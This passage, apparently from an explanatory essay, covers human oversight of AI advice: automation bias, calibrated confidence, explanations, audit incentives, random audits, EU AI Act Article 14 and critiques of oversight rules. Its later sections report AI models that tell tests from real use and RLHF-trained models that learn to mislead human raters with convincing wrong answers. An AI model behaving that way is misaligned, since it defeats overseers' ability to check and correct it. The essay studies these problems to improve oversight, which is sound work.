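Deciding first can make people reject good advice too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This fits Yaniv's experiments, in which people who had committed to an estimate gave too little weight to advice.

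A general shift away from an AI's advice may do little harm if the AI is right three times out of four, but if it is right 999 times out of 1,000, nearly every extra disagreement is a mistake. With such an accurate AI, deciding before seeing its answer is more useful for choosing which answers to investigate. The bookkeeper could treat a disagreement as a reason to check the tax code, but not as a reason to overrule the system.

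### Showing confidence and giving reasons

An advisor's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it marks as 90% likely to be right should be right. Calibrated scores let people concentrate on the doubtful cases.

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people follow an AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't much help someone who finds the same question difficult.

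Confidence scores are hardest to verify when they are very high, which is where they matter most when errors are rare. By the rule of three, an organization would need to check about 3,000 answers marked 99.9% certain, and find no errors, to conclude with 95% confidence that such answers are wrong no more than once in 1,000.

Explanations might help people recognize wrong advice, but they can also make it more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment reacted similarly to a display with more verdicts and explanations.

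One reason may be that explanations often don't accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model imitated the first perfectly, the first would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. They recommend that experts instead test an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

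Explanations work better when they make an answer quicker to check. In five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze alone. For the bookkeeper, a link to the exact paragraph of the tax code would have this effect, while a fluent summary of the system's reasoning might only reassure her. But even the link wouldn't show her that another paragraph overrides it.

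### Rewarding people for thinking for themselves

Even a person who knows exactly how good an AI is may follow it when she would do better alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* derives this from a short model. Suppose a right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out the answer herself costs her λ in effort. She will accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

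If avoiding the effort of solving a case is worth $1 to a person, and a right answer is worth $10 more to her than a wrong one, she will accept advice from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus for each case she solves correctly herself removes this bias if it equals the value of the avoided effort divided by her chance of being right.

Joshua Holstein, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or identify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to identify the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had identified the photograph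 themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

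The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the differences in overall accuracy as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance would often produce gaps that small. The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images suggests that the group with this bonus identified about 15 images correctly in five minutes, compared with 16 for the group without a bonus.

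The researchers interpret the fourth row of the table as gaming, in which people pretended to solve an image to collect the bonus and then copied the AI. Some participants admitted doing this. But people who solve more images themselves will also reach the AI's answer more often without copying it, so the figures probably overstate the gaming.

This kind of bonus suits work in which people are sometimes better than the AI and can tell when they are. If the AI is better at everything, a bonus for ignoring it pays people to make mistakes. The bonus for seeded errors avoids this because it rewards only successful corrections.

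### Late feedback and random audits

The bookkeeper may not find out that an answer was wrong until the tax office writes to her two years later. Her firm can still learn from the letter if it has kept her question, the AI's answer and a note of what she checked. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the AI made a mistake, she misread its answer, or the client gave her the wrong figures.

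Late feedback is also biased. The tax office is more likely to write about a deduction that was too large than one that was too small, so the firm hears little about mistakes that cost its clients money. Similarly, an employer can learn that an AI recommended a poor recruit but seldom learns that it rejected a good one.

A random audit avoids this bias. The firm draws a random sample of the AI's answers and has a specialist research the same questions without seeing those answers. If she finds no errors in 300 answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, with about 95% confidence. The bound covers most errors the bookkeeper would have missed, because the specialist redid the research. The main drawback is the time this takes the specialist.

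Audits of ordinary work also avoid a problem with safety testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this testing less reliable. An AI can't tell during a task whether it will be audited if the firm chooses at random which work to audit after the work is done.

A random audit is a poor way to catch individual mistakes. If the system errs once in 1,000 answers, an audit of 150 will probably find none. An audit is much better at revealing a rise in the error rate. If a software update raises the rate to 2%, 150 careful checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

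### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
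- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules probably wouldn't cover the bookkeeper's system, since ordinary tax advice isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

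Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI that forms part of products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

The evidence on monitoring suggests that awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In Skitka's experiments, telling people to verify the aid's instructions didn't help significantly, and training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm some identifications made by remote biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places. Adding a second person didn't significantly help Skitka's participants either, but checking a face is a different task, and the article requires each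 person to verify the identification separately.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which oversight is effective only if errors are detectable, the people in charge can identify them, and those people can then do something useful about them. An organization could meet the last condition with a stop button and still fail the first two. If regulators read the word "effectively" in Article 14 this way, a company would have to show that its reviewers actually catch errors, and it could use their results on planted errors as evidence.

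### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government can justify adopting a flawed algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

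*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people information about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions. Participants had anchored on the score and reproduced the algorithm's pattern, which a human overseer is supposed to correct.

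Green proposes that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public should then be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of expecting individual reviewers to make up for a bad system. Green does not want governments to remove people and let algorithms decide.

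People do more than catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists other contributions: users' context, preferences and expertise, and their ability to adapt when requirements change or something unexpected happens. A bookkeeper may know that a client plans to sell his business next year, which could make otherwise correct advice wrong for him. A person can also have legal authority that a machine lacks, and someone harmed by a decision may want a human to explain it and put it right.

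The argument from accountability is weaker when the responsible person couldn't have known better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behavior be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without the means to check them doesn't meet this condition. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Rafaela Vasquez had more control than such a reviewer because she could have watched the road, but she was the only person prosecutors charged over the Uber crash.

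These replies support keeping people in charge of decisions about values, exceptions and complaints. They don't rebut Green's claim that people are poor at catching an algorithm's rare mistakes. An organization that cites them should give its staff the time and information they need to make those decisions.

### When the same reviewers train the AI

Human judgment also shapes AI systems before anyone uses them. In training by human feedback, raters score a model's answers or choose between them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind the raters prefer, including answers with errors the raters can't see.

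Suppose raters approve every answer in which they notice no mistake. If the model errs in a share p of its answers and raters notice a share d of the errors, then

approval rate = 1 − pd

A developer can raise a model's approval rate among raters by making errors rarer or by making them harder to notice. A model that errs on 4% of questions gets 96% approval if raters notice every error. A model that errs on 10% gets 98% if raters miss four out of five errors. Training on rater approval would favor the second model, although it is wrong two and a half times as often.

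Training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch, even if nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming tasks. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, and they approved more of its wrong answers.

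This also makes old seeded errors less useful. If a developer tests raters with mistakes that people caught in an earlier model, the raters may do well because people can catch mistakes of that kind. The new model has learned to avoid those kinds of mistakes, so its remaining errors will be harder to find than the ones in the test. Where an outside check exists, as with proofs and some computer programs, developers can avoid much of the problem by using that check as the reward. For tax advice, they would need expert audits or real outcomes, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

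### Where reviewers are most useful

An organization with a limited budget can ask people to approve every case or give them fewer cases and more time for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses three common terms for human oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance.

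A hypothetical firm's AI answers 10,000 questions a year and gets 10 wrong, and each error costs the firm $1,000. Eight of the errors are among 500 questions that staff can recognize as unusual. A quick check of an answer costs $1 and catches half of all errors, while a careful check costs $15 and catches all of them. Reviewers never override a right answer.

| Plan | Cost | Errors caught | Gain or loss |
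|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of every answer | $10,000 | 5 | −$5,000 |
| Quick check of the 500 unusual answers | $500 | 4 | +$3,500 |
| The same, plus a careful audit of 150 others at random | $2,750 | 4 | +$1,250 |

Checking only the unusual answers catches nearly as many errors as checking every answer, with a twentieth of the work. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of the errors they see than assumed in the table, because 1.6% of the answers they check are wrong instead of 0.1%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

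The audit is worth its $2,250 because it is the only part of the plan that covers ordinary questions. If an update raised the error rate on those questions to 2%, the resulting 190 mistakes a year would cost $190,000. With audits spread evenly over the year, finding the first error would take about 50 audits on average, or roughly four months. A firm that expects frequent updates should therefore concentrate its audits in the weeks after each update.

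This plan works only if people can recognize unusual questions in advance. Checking those questions won't catch errors on ones that look routine. Some work also can't wait for an audit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI agents as they work, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions and reviewing their output doesn't reliably reveal their errors. Requiring human approval every time still makes sense for a few of these actions, such as deleting a database or firing a missile, provided that the reviewer has enough time and independent information to refuse.

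Someone must also be able to stop the system when an audit finds a problem. Robbie Miller emailed Uber's executives a warning about their test cars, but the cars were still on the road five days later. A firm can make stopping easier by deciding in advance which findings will trigger a shutdown and who can order one without asking the people whose bonuses depend on the system. The firm also needs another way to do the work. If the bookkeeper's firm has let its staff forget how to research a tax question, it may keep using a system it knows is faulty.
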